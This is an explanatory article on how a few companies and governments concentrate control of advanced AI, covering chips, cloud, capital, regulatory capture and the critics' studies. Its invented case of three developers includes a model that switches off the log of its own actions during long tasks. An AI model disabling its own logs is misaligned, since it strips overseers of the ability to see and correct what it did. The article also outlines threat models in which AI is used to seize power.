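# Industrial capture of advanced AI: the safety risks of development concentrated in a few companies and governments

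## What industrial capture means and who builds advanced AI

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), industrial capture means that a few companies control the resources, knowledge and decisions that determine how the technology develops. The resources are chiefly computer chips, data centres, data and trained researchers. American companies hold most of them, and a second group of companies works in China. Some critics and researchers consider this concentration a safety problem in itself. They argue that if a handful of firms build the most capable systems, everyone's safety depends on those firms' incentives and rivalries, and on the few governments that deal with them. Others think that having only a few builders is safer because they are easier to watch.

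### Where the term comes from

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Meredith Whittaker, 2021) compared the technology industry's influence over AI research with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War, and described both as capture. Whittaker once led a research group at Google and is now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She was mainly worried about what university researchers could still study and say.

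The label spread to the whole sector through the *Financial Times*. In *Risk of 'industrial capture' looms over AI revolution*, published on 23 March, Madhumita Murgia (2023) wrote that a few individuals and corporations controlled much of the field's resources and knowledge, and would therefore shape its effects on everyone. Murgia credited the phrase to "AI experts" and named Whittaker's essay as a forerunner. The later sense is much broader than the earlier one because it covers the products that billions of people use as well as the independence of professors.

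Murgia's numbers came from a paper that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson had published in *Science* earlier the same month. They compared companies with universities on the inputs and outputs of AI research. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The number of AI faculty whom companies hired away had risen eightfold since 2006. As a proxy for computing power, the researchers used the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training). In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones by this measure.

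Companies also built a growing share of the largest AI models, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that a company, alone or with a university partner, held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Ahmed told Murgia that many of the researchers the team had spoken to had given up lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete.

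These older figures show AI moving from universities into industry, which is slightly different from industrial capture. They do not show how many companies share the industrial part, and a field with fifty strong firms could have produced the same 96%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, industry now produces over 90% of the models that the survey counts as notable, so its share has had little room to grow. But a small number of organisations increasingly build the leading systems. Those organisations also withhold more information, including training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, so anyone who tried to repeat the 2023 count of the largest models today would lack much of the data.

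### Regulatory and epistemic capture

The word "capture" is often used for two older ideas as well. One is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, treating regulation as something an industry can acquire, much as it acquires other inputs. The state can benefit an industry by keeping out competitors, handing out subsidies and propping up prices. Producers gain a lot from each such favour and have good reason to organise for it, while the cost is spread in small amounts across a public that barely notices. Later scholars have tightened the definition. A common version requires that a policy goes against the public interest and that it can be traced to industry influence, most familiarly through lobbying money. The second condition matters because regulators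 need to talk to the firms they regulate, and not all of that talk is capture.

Industrial and regulatory capture can occur separately. One of Stigler's cases of regulatory capture was occupational licensing, in which trades with many small practitioners win laws that restrict entry. A regulator could also stay independent even if three firms owned every data centre.

Epistemic capture is industry influence over research, expertise and news coverage, and so over what people believe about the industry. It does not require anyone to lie. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a mechanism called industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. This changes the mix of published work even though each funded scientist is sincere. Companies can also fund sound research on other causes of a harm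 linked to their products, as tobacco companies did when they promoted studies of asbestos as a cause of lung cancer.

How far this has happened in AI is harder to establish than the PhD figures. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that such papers attract more citations than others and are more insular. This is evidence of their prominence, but it doesn't show that the funding changed their conclusions. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes corporate researchers as concentrating on work done before a product's release, such as testing and alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), and giving less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The boundaries between the terms are not fixed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Abeba Birhane and colleagues, 2026) counts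 influence over public discourse and knowledge as one category of regulatory capture.

### Chips, cloud, capital and models

The AI industry has layers, each dependent on the one below, and the number of firms varies by layer.

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated part of AI development. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and according to Stanford HAI, almost all of it comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Several firms design chips that TSMC makes, including Google and Nvidia, the largest of them.

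Cloud computing, the renting out of data centres, is the layer above chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate it. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion, 39% more than a year before, and Google's more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). A developer without its own data centres has to make a deal with one of these companies. The best-known deal is the early one between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, OpenAI got cloud computing at a fraction of its cost, and Microsoft got billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue.

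Capital spending now exceeds any sum in the *Science* paper. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Analysts cited by Business Standard put the total at $207 billion. The companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026, including about $220 billion by Amazon and at least $135 billion by Meta, the smallest spender. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. Still, the $1.5 billion that US civilian agencies allocated to AI in 2021 would have covered less than one day of the four companies' spending.

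Even these four companies can no longer pay for all this out of earnings. Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the quarter, and Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing a $95 billion issue of securities by Meta, in effect helping a customer to buy from them. According to the same summary, SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

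The top layer is the models. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the United States the leading ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI with GPT, Google with Gemini, and Meta with Muse. xAI is spending heavily to keep up. In China the leading ones are Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, Alibaba with Qwen, Z.ai with GLM, and DeepSeek. The layers overlap a good deal. Google designs chips, rents out data centres, builds models and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, as do Amazon and Microsoft.

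### How close the rivals are

The few firms building the most advanced AI compete closely. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models released by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba between 9 and 18 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting. One setting lower, the leading models are all tied at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

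Another measure is Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings using the Elo system from chess. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the week to 22 November, Google's best model scored 1527, Meta's 1511 and Anthropic's 1506. Under the standard Elo formula, Google's 21-point lead over Anthropic means its model would win about 53 votes in 100 between the two. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked 22nd with 1488 and would still win about 44 votes in 100 against Google's. Arena measures which answers people prefer, which is not quite the same as what a model can do. OpenAI's models are strong on most tests, but none was in that week's top ten.

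All eight of the November releases were closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's own service or a partner's. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run, so their developers cannot undo a release. Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that capture is complete, and how strong that reason is depends on how far they trail closed models.

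Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

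Other methods give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to the four months that the research group Epoch AI reported. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a lag of four to six months on public tests, whose questions anyone can see, and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, in which case the shorter estimates somewhat understate the lag. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release one, which would make the true lag longer than any public comparison can show.

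People who have a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that the setup Mozilla lists for running it requires 64 or more specialised chips. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that open weights have spread capability much more widely than revenue.

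The supply of open models also depends on a few companies' decisions. Nearly all the largest and best ones come from China, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article on the research firm RedMonk's work. Meta used to publish the weights of its leading models but has since turned to closed ones. Moonshot tightened the licence terms for a newer generation of its Kimi models.

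### Why costs favour a few builders

Developers pay most of the cost of an advanced model before it has any customers. They must pay for chips, buildings, electricity, engineers and many experiments, and the cost is much the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that these fixed costs favour firms that can finance a large project internally or reserve scarce chips years ahead. It also argues that the advantage compounds, because more computing power makes better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue buys more computing power. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a developer that adds no computing power for two years faces rivals with about eleven times as much.

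Google and Meta have an advantage because they can draw on advertising revenue, according to the @IT account, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI must keep growing to justify valuations near a trillion dollars. Open-weight start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are in an even harder position. All this spending gives the leaders a lead of months. The price of any given ability falls soon after an open-weight model reaches it, so the leaders have to spend again to stay ahead.

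### The part governments play

Governments take part in four ways, and the same government often does several at once. They buy AI systems for their ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies. They also fund AI, though this matters less in the United States, where private money far exceeds public money, than in China, where the state backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through an $8 billion fund and other means, according to @IT.

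As regulators, governments decide who can have which technology. US export rules forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

The fourth role is protector, since export rules also shield American developers from competition. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicitly training their models on the output of American ones, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American firms' use of Chinese models. Google and OpenAI were among 235 companies that signed a letter against restrictions on open models, and Mozilla reported that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. But in 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up,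 concluded that "the consolidation of the AI industry threatens U.S. technological competitiveness". Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up to the *Science* paper, quotes this finding.

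## The argument that concentration is a danger of its own

The argument that concentration is dangerous in itself depends as much on the ties between governments and AI companies as on the small number of companies. It has five steps.

1. Only a few companies or state projects can build the most capable systems.
2. Those few decide which systems to train, how to test them and when to release them.
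3. Their decisions answer to revenue, investors, rivals and the favour of governments.
4. The officials who should check them depend on them for expertise, military tools and economic growth.
5. So one set of incentives can disable several safeguards at once.

In a 2026 column for the *Indian Express*, Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa wrote about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". They asked why, if the companies think their systems could have consequences for all of civilisation, firms competing for capital and advantage still decide how fast to proceed.

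### What supports each step

The costs that keep the number of developers small are still rising. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026, and reports that the three big cloud companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But open-weight models trail by only a few months, so this step in the argument holds only if a lead of that length matters. It could matter a great deal for a model that helps to build its successor, but very little for a chatbot.

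Outsiders know little about how developers make decisions. The companies keep much of what they learn from internal tests private, and they use more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. In early 2026, most of their risk management was still voluntary.

The incentives are easiest to see in research spending. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), making a model larger reliably improves it, and customers pay for that, but research on preventing rare and uncertain disasters brings no reliable advantage, so companies neglect it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*: a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. They surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, showing them each other's anonymous answers between rounds.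 The experts rated developers, who can lose money through lawsuits and bad publicity, as moderately to highly vulnerable to most AI risks, and users and the public as highly to extremely vulnerable.

Sharma and Monalisa cite Palantir, which sells operational software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing, as an example of officials' dependence on companies. Governments that work through such systems need the companies that run them. Developers also depend on governments, which can threaten them with lost contracts or new export rules. Still, the argument only requires that officials have something to lose by acting.

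The last step in the argument is that safeguards protect much less if they tend to fail together. Suppose a dangerous model has to get past a company's own testers, an outside reviewer and a regulator, and each of them misses one dangerous model in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same model one time in a thousand. But suppose that one time in twenty, a race with a rival is so close that all three fail together, and that otherwise they fail independently, just often enough for each still to miss one in ten overall. All three then miss the same model about one time in twenty, fifty times as often. Checking the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the change.

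These numbers are invented, but Saeri and colleagues have a similar worry about real institutions. Their experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks. Competition penalises careful developers and tempts them to press officials for weaker rules, so developers and governments are "at risk of weakening together rather than compensating for one another".

### Three routes to catastrophe

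The first route is carelessness under pressure, which requires no bad intentions. A developer shortens its tests because a rival is about to release a model, and the rival does the same. This competitive pressure to spend less on safety is called race dynamics. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that drug companies, which also compete to be first, rarely cut safety in this way because regulators must approve a drug before anyone can sell it and a harmful drug exposes its maker to enormous liability. If they are right, rivalry leads to carelessness only where nobody outside the race sets a minimum standard.

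A second route is deliberate seizure of power, in which the AI does exactly what its owners want. In the extreme case, as Stead and Hobbs define it, AI lets one actor or a small group acquire great power, they use that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Rulers and company heads have always needed generals, officials and staff who could refuse to cooperate, and AI that did those people's work would remove that check. The most obvious version is a coup. A slower one is a company dictating terms to governments that can no longer run without its models. More rivals would make a seizure harder but could make developers more careless, which is one reason people who worry about concentration disagree about the remedy.

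In the third route, a known error goes uncorrected because the people who could correct it benefit from it. Grey and Segerie call this indifference. Their examples are tobacco companies that kept selling cigarettes after their own research had linked them to cancer; the maker of OxyContin, which marketed the painkiller even though it knew the drug was addictive; and Ford, which produced the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. In all three cases, courts, regulators or journalists with no stake in the sales eventually stepped in. With AI, these outsiders might have a stake, if ministries relied on the faulty model or the economy depended on its maker's investment.

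### An invented case

Imagine three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, in one country. Alder has planned six weeks of tests for a new model. Birch announces that it will release a model in three weeks, so Alder cuts its tests to two weeks. In the second week, Alder's testers find that the model sometimes switches off the log of its own actions on long tasks. They ask for four more weeks to find out why. Alder has published a safety commitment to delay any model that reaches a stated level of danger, but its wording lets management judge whether a model has reached that level. Management decides to patch the model rather than delay it.

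The government's safety office has eight staff, two of them on loan from Alder. It asks for the test results, gets a summary, and raises no objection. The defence ministry has already ordered the model, and the finance ministry is counting on Alder's data centres for much of the year's growth.

Four months later an engineer at the national grid operator notices gaps in the model's logs. By now hospitals and the defence ministry use the model too. A recall would hand Alder's contracts to Birch and leave the ministry without a system it relies on, so Alder issues another patch and the office accepts it. That winter the model mishandles a fault on the grid. Nobody can reconstruct what it did, and much of the country has no power for weeks.

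Alder's own staff found the fault in time, so an independent evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests a developer's models or safety practices, was not needed to find it. An evaluator would have changed the outcome at the release decision if it could have held the model back for the four extra weeks and had nothing to gain from its release. The same rule would have had to apply to Birch, because otherwise Alder would have lost customers by waiting, and ministers would have had a reason to overrule the evaluator. A body with the power to order a recall after the engineer's report would have offered a second chance, though a more disruptive one. A fourth developer would have changed little. The case does not show how often such things happen, and an evaluator with the power to stop dangerous releases could also stop harmless ones.

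### How it differs from other dangers

The invented case involves some misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, because nobody wanted the model to switch off its logs. A theory of misalignment would explain why the model did so, but not why Alder knew about it and released the model anyway. The seizure route requires no misalignment at all, because a model that perfectly obeys its owner is more useful to an owner who wants to take power.

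Preventing misuse by outsiders, such as criminals or terrorists, calls for limits on who can use a model. Those limits give people inside the company and the government a larger advantage over everyone else, so a good defence against misuse can make concentration worse.

Competition authorities have a different worry about concentration, that monopolists charge too much and produce too little. They would consider a market with three fierce rivals and falling prices healthy, yet companies are most likely to be careless under pressure in such a market. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes one way monopoly could also increase the safety risk. Companies earning monopoly profits would have more money for chips and staff, and so might build more powerful and more dangerous models sooner.

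Concentration also carries a purely technical risk. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British rules for keeping essential services running, compares reliance on a few AI models to a monoculture, where one fault hits every firm at once. This weakness would exist even if a charity ran the models. Concentrated decision-making adds the risk that the people in charge are slow to fix the fault.

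### Where risk classifications put it

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) traced severe harm from advanced AI to misuse or accident. They named three problems for regulators: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm, and models can spread quickly. They did not list concentration, which is nearly the opposite of models spreading. They did conclude that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, although several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

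The international reports that governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park have treated concentration inconsistently. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed market concentration as a risk and warned that it could centralise decisions in a few companies to an unprecedented degree. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept a section on "market concentration and single points of failure". The 2026 edition lists only risks to labour markets and human autonomy as systemic, and moves the pressure to choose speed over safety and the reliance on a few models to a chapter on why AI risks are hard to manage. The writers explain that they narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless wrote in a foreword that the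 2026 edition covers concentration of power.

Grey and Segerie class power concentration, in which a very small group can decide important matters and no one can stop it, as a systemic risk, alongside mass unemployment. They put race dynamics and indifference in a separate group of "risk amplifiers", which make every other risk more likely and more severe. The list of 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, taken from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also has separate entries for power centralisation and competitive dynamics.

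If companies and governments carry on as they are, those experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 18% from power centralisation and 16.6% from competitive dynamics. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimates fell to 11% and 7%. All these estimates are probably too high, because the panel consisted of AI risk specialists, who tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. The definition of power centralisation also includes unequal sharing of AI's benefits, which makes it considerably broader than the argument here.

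### Whether concentration only amplifies other risks

Someone could accept all five steps and still deny that concentration is a danger of its own. On this view, people are harmed when a model malfunctions or someone uses it as a weapon, and concentration only makes those events more likely, so safety work should go into preventing them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not dismiss concentration, but holds that it does not establish a catastrophe by itself. Anyone who predicts one has to show how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why nobody corrects it, with separate evidence for each link.

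The objection is right about how to classify carelessness, since the grid in the invented case failed because of a fault in a model. But even as an amplifier, the pressure is not safe to leave alone. In the numerical example, making all three safeguards flawless except during close races would lower their joint failure rate only from 5.01% to 5%. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from their shared exposure to the race, and only a check that the race does not affect would remove it.

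The objection fails for the seizure of power, where nothing malfunctions and the harm is that a few people hold power nobody can take away. Grey and Segerie define misuse broadly enough to include states and corporations, so a seizure could count as misuse. But the usual remedy for misuse is to restrict access, which would make this problem worse, and that is a good reason to treat the two separately. An uncorrected error is an intermediate case, because something else causes the error but concentration keeps it from being fixed.

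The expert survey gives this reply modest support. The estimated risk from power centralisation started higher than that from competitive dynamics, but fell by only 7 percentage points with precautions, compared with about 10 for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger falls may reflect higher starting risks, but that cannot explain why the higher risk fell less here. The uncertainty ranges for the two starting figures overlap almost entirely, however, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

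Most of the argument can be tested. Researchers can count the developers able to train a leading model and measure how far the others lag. Laws and contracts show who can delay a release. Researchers can check whether rivals change a developer's behaviour by comparing how long it tests its models and how well it keeps its promises when a competitor is close and when it has a clear lead. Officials' dependence on companies should show in contracts, in staff moving between ministries and companies, and above all in whether regulators enforce rules against their own suppliers. The claim that safeguards fail together is harder to test, because researchers need cases where several failed and evidence that they failed for the same reason. The claim about seizure of power is harder still to test. The experts disagreed especially widely about power centralisation, which Saeri and colleagues attribute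 to the lack of past cases from which to estimate how often it happens.

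## The critics of corporate capture

One group of critics thinks capture has already happened. Most are university researchers, campaigners or former technology workers, and they pay more attention to who funds AI research and who shapes the laws about it than to what a future model might do. They think universities and governments depend too heavily on a few companies to act as a check on them.

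### The Cold War comparison

Whittaker's 2021 essay is still the usual starting point for critiques of corporate capture. She argued that AI's successes in the 2010s came from applying old methods with the enormous amounts of data and computing power that a few companies had collected, and owed little to new scientific ideas. Academics who wanted to work on the most prestigious problems therefore depended on those companies for these resources and had good reason not to annoy them.

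According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, the ties she described included company-sponsored PhD programmes, company offices on campuses, and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define fairness. Some professors hold two posts, drawing a company salary while publishing under their university's name. The companies also provide the software that researchers use. Birhane and colleagues quote a line from the essay saying that the companies "make the water in which AI research swims".

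Military agencies supplied about 80% of US federal research money in the 1950s, and a disproportionate share went to Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the two leading centres of AI research. In Whittaker's Cold War comparison, this funding quietly steered what academics studied, and those who objected were treated harshly. She cites a 1992 report that the Army had accused a critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme known as Star Wars, of falsifying credentials. She also cites a 2020 report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. In the month of that report, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who had criticised its work on large language models, though the company called it a resignation. Gebru later founded an independent research institute with $3.7 million from foundations.

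The comparison works better for researchers' dependence on funders than for funders' power to punish them. In the 1950s the military was by far the largest funder, whereas a researcher who offends Google today can still ask Amazon or a foundation for support. Companies have a stronger hold than the military did in one respect, because they hire most new AI PhDs. The essay also predates ChatGPT, which came from OpenAI rather than one of the established giants. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud, so its rise does little to weaken the claim about dependence.

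### Concentration as the main danger

The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, has extended the argument from universities to markets and governments. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, the institute's executive director, Kak (2023), told ministers and company heads at the Bletchley Park summit that the push for ever larger models would entrench a handful of companies, because only they control the chips, cloud services and data these models need. Kak had little faith in the voluntary testing agreement that the British prime minister announced there, arguing that developers would have no reason to change a product in ways that hurt profits unless the law required the tests and attached consequences to the results.

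In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders called the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They think local protests against data centres may even suit the companies by distracting from their much larger aim of capturing the value that whole industries, such as software and legal services, now create.

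They also doubt that such protests work against a company with enough money. When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and won a settlement that let the project go ahead. The case supports the wider complaint that some public bodies are too weak to refuse companies, though it is not quite capture, since the officials voted against the project.

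### Counting capture in the news

Examples like these are easy to collect but hard to combine into an overall picture. The most ambitious attempt is a study that Birhane and colleagues published in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports on AI regulation, and the team reviewed earlier research on capture by the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories.

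| Category | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying; private meetings with regulators; political contributions; economic threats against governments |
| Conflicting involvement | Officials moving to companies or the reverse (the "revolving door"); direct involvement in rule-making without a mandate; officials' stakes in companies |
| Market influence | Setting standards through consortia; setting standards through monopoly; enlisting smaller firms to oppose a policy; economic threats against competitors |
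| Elusion of law | Disregarding laws; misinterpreting laws; relocating development and labour; moving to places with weak rules; retaliating against whistleblowers and authorities; bribery |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | Sponsoring events; funding research and education; public campaigns; hyping technology; playing the victim; playing down harms; speculative studies; "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of ethics without acting on it; governments adopting industry's framing; passing off private interests as public ones |

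The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool of 100 that they had collected because it concerned capture and had shared with one another in a private forum. To find the other 75, they searched Google News for stories on AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain around four events: the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the later summits in South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. Keeping only Reuters stories with certain words in the headline left 683, and a manual check for relevance and credibility left 181, from which the team sampled 75.

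Two researchers read each article separately, marked the mechanisms they saw and copied out the passages that supported each one. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one annotator had labelled a story about the French developer Mistral's partnership with a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The team removed the label after deciding that coercion had to involve an explicit threat.

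The final count was 249 instances, of which 170 came from the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The ten most common mechanisms made up half of the instances, and all ten were ways of shaping public debate, eluding the law or influencing policy directly. Apart from ways of shaping public debate, the most common mechanisms were disregarding existing laws (17%) and misinterpreting them (14%), mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Birhane and colleagues do not say what these two percentages are out of, but their other counts add up only if they are percentages of articles.

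They also recorded the arguments used to justify such conduct, and found at least one in 49 articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. These were followed by appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in a race, and appeals to competitiveness, which appeared in 12. In eight articles, an appeal to competitiveness appeared alongside a government repeating industry's view of the matter. This may be the finding most relevant to capture, because it concerns what officials did as well as what companies wanted.

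The two sets of articles give very different results. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own pool and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. The higher figures largely reflect how the pool came about. The Reuters figures are a better guide, but only to what one news agency reports, so they miss private meetings that nobody hears about. The team also searched headlines for words that included "antitrust" and the names of big companies, so companies in legal trouble were probably more likely to get into the sample.

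Some of the instances are not capture in the usual sense. For example, a story about a privacy regulator pursuing a company could count as disregard for the law, even though the regulator is doing its job. The annotators' early disagreement is less worrying than it looks, since exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 labels to choose from. Still, another team might well have reached a different total.

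Birhane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the study descriptive and interpretive, and state that it does not measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics changed any law. According to a comment in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. Yet they conclude by urging policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which a count of news reports cannot justify. The study is mainly useful as a checklist of 27 specific things to look for when someone suspects capture in a particular law.

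### What people close to policy describe

Interviews can reveal some of the corporate influence that newspapers don't report. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on US AI policy how companies influence it. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others and supply the default standards and measurements. Thirteen named advocacy aimed at legislators, and ten named academic capture, in which companies direct research agendas or promote particular researchers.

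Nine of the seventeen experts mentioned information management, seven mentioned the news media, and seven mentioned the deference that officials show to high-status companies. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. The experts' impressions cannot show how often any of this succeeds. But they and the news study, which used quite different methods, both suggest that controlling how people discuss AI is a more common tactic than lobbying in the narrow sense.

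Safety work can itself become part of that control. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Yew and Judge argued in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. This can happen even when companies act in good faith. Suppose a company develops a test for dangerous behaviour and offers to run it on every new model. A regulator without its own test may well accept, especially if the test is good, and the company then decides what to measure.

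The evidence is against the critics' concern that companies might also overwhelm officials with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. Tran and colleagues extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal consultations related to AI. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments did. Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work, as 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for over half of all such citations.

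Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This conclusion doesn't cover lobbying, the media or congressional hearings, which companies can also use. The business group in the data includes many firms that do not build advanced AI. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Companies with direct access to senior officials may also see little reason to write well-referenced public comments.

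### What the critics want done

Most of the critics' remedies would give officials and researchers sources of expertise and funding other than the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research from independent sources. Birhane and colleagues want independent audits, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and binding rules on contact between governments and industry, modeled on those in tobacco control.

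Schneier and Sanders go further and want to change the industry itself. They would tax AI computation, which would return some of the profits to the public and make companies pay more of their energy costs. They also favour public financing of election campaigns and publicly developed AI systems. In a second essay, *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), they add strong enforcement of competition law. Their example of public AI is Apertus, which Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built with licensed data, hydropower and existing public computers. Apertus is not among the leading models, so it is better evidence that public bodies can build useful AI than that they can match the companies.

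Some of the same critics reject open models as a cheaper remedy. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, found that the most open systems allow outsiders some oversight and experimentation, but that openness alone does not change the concentration of power. Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it.

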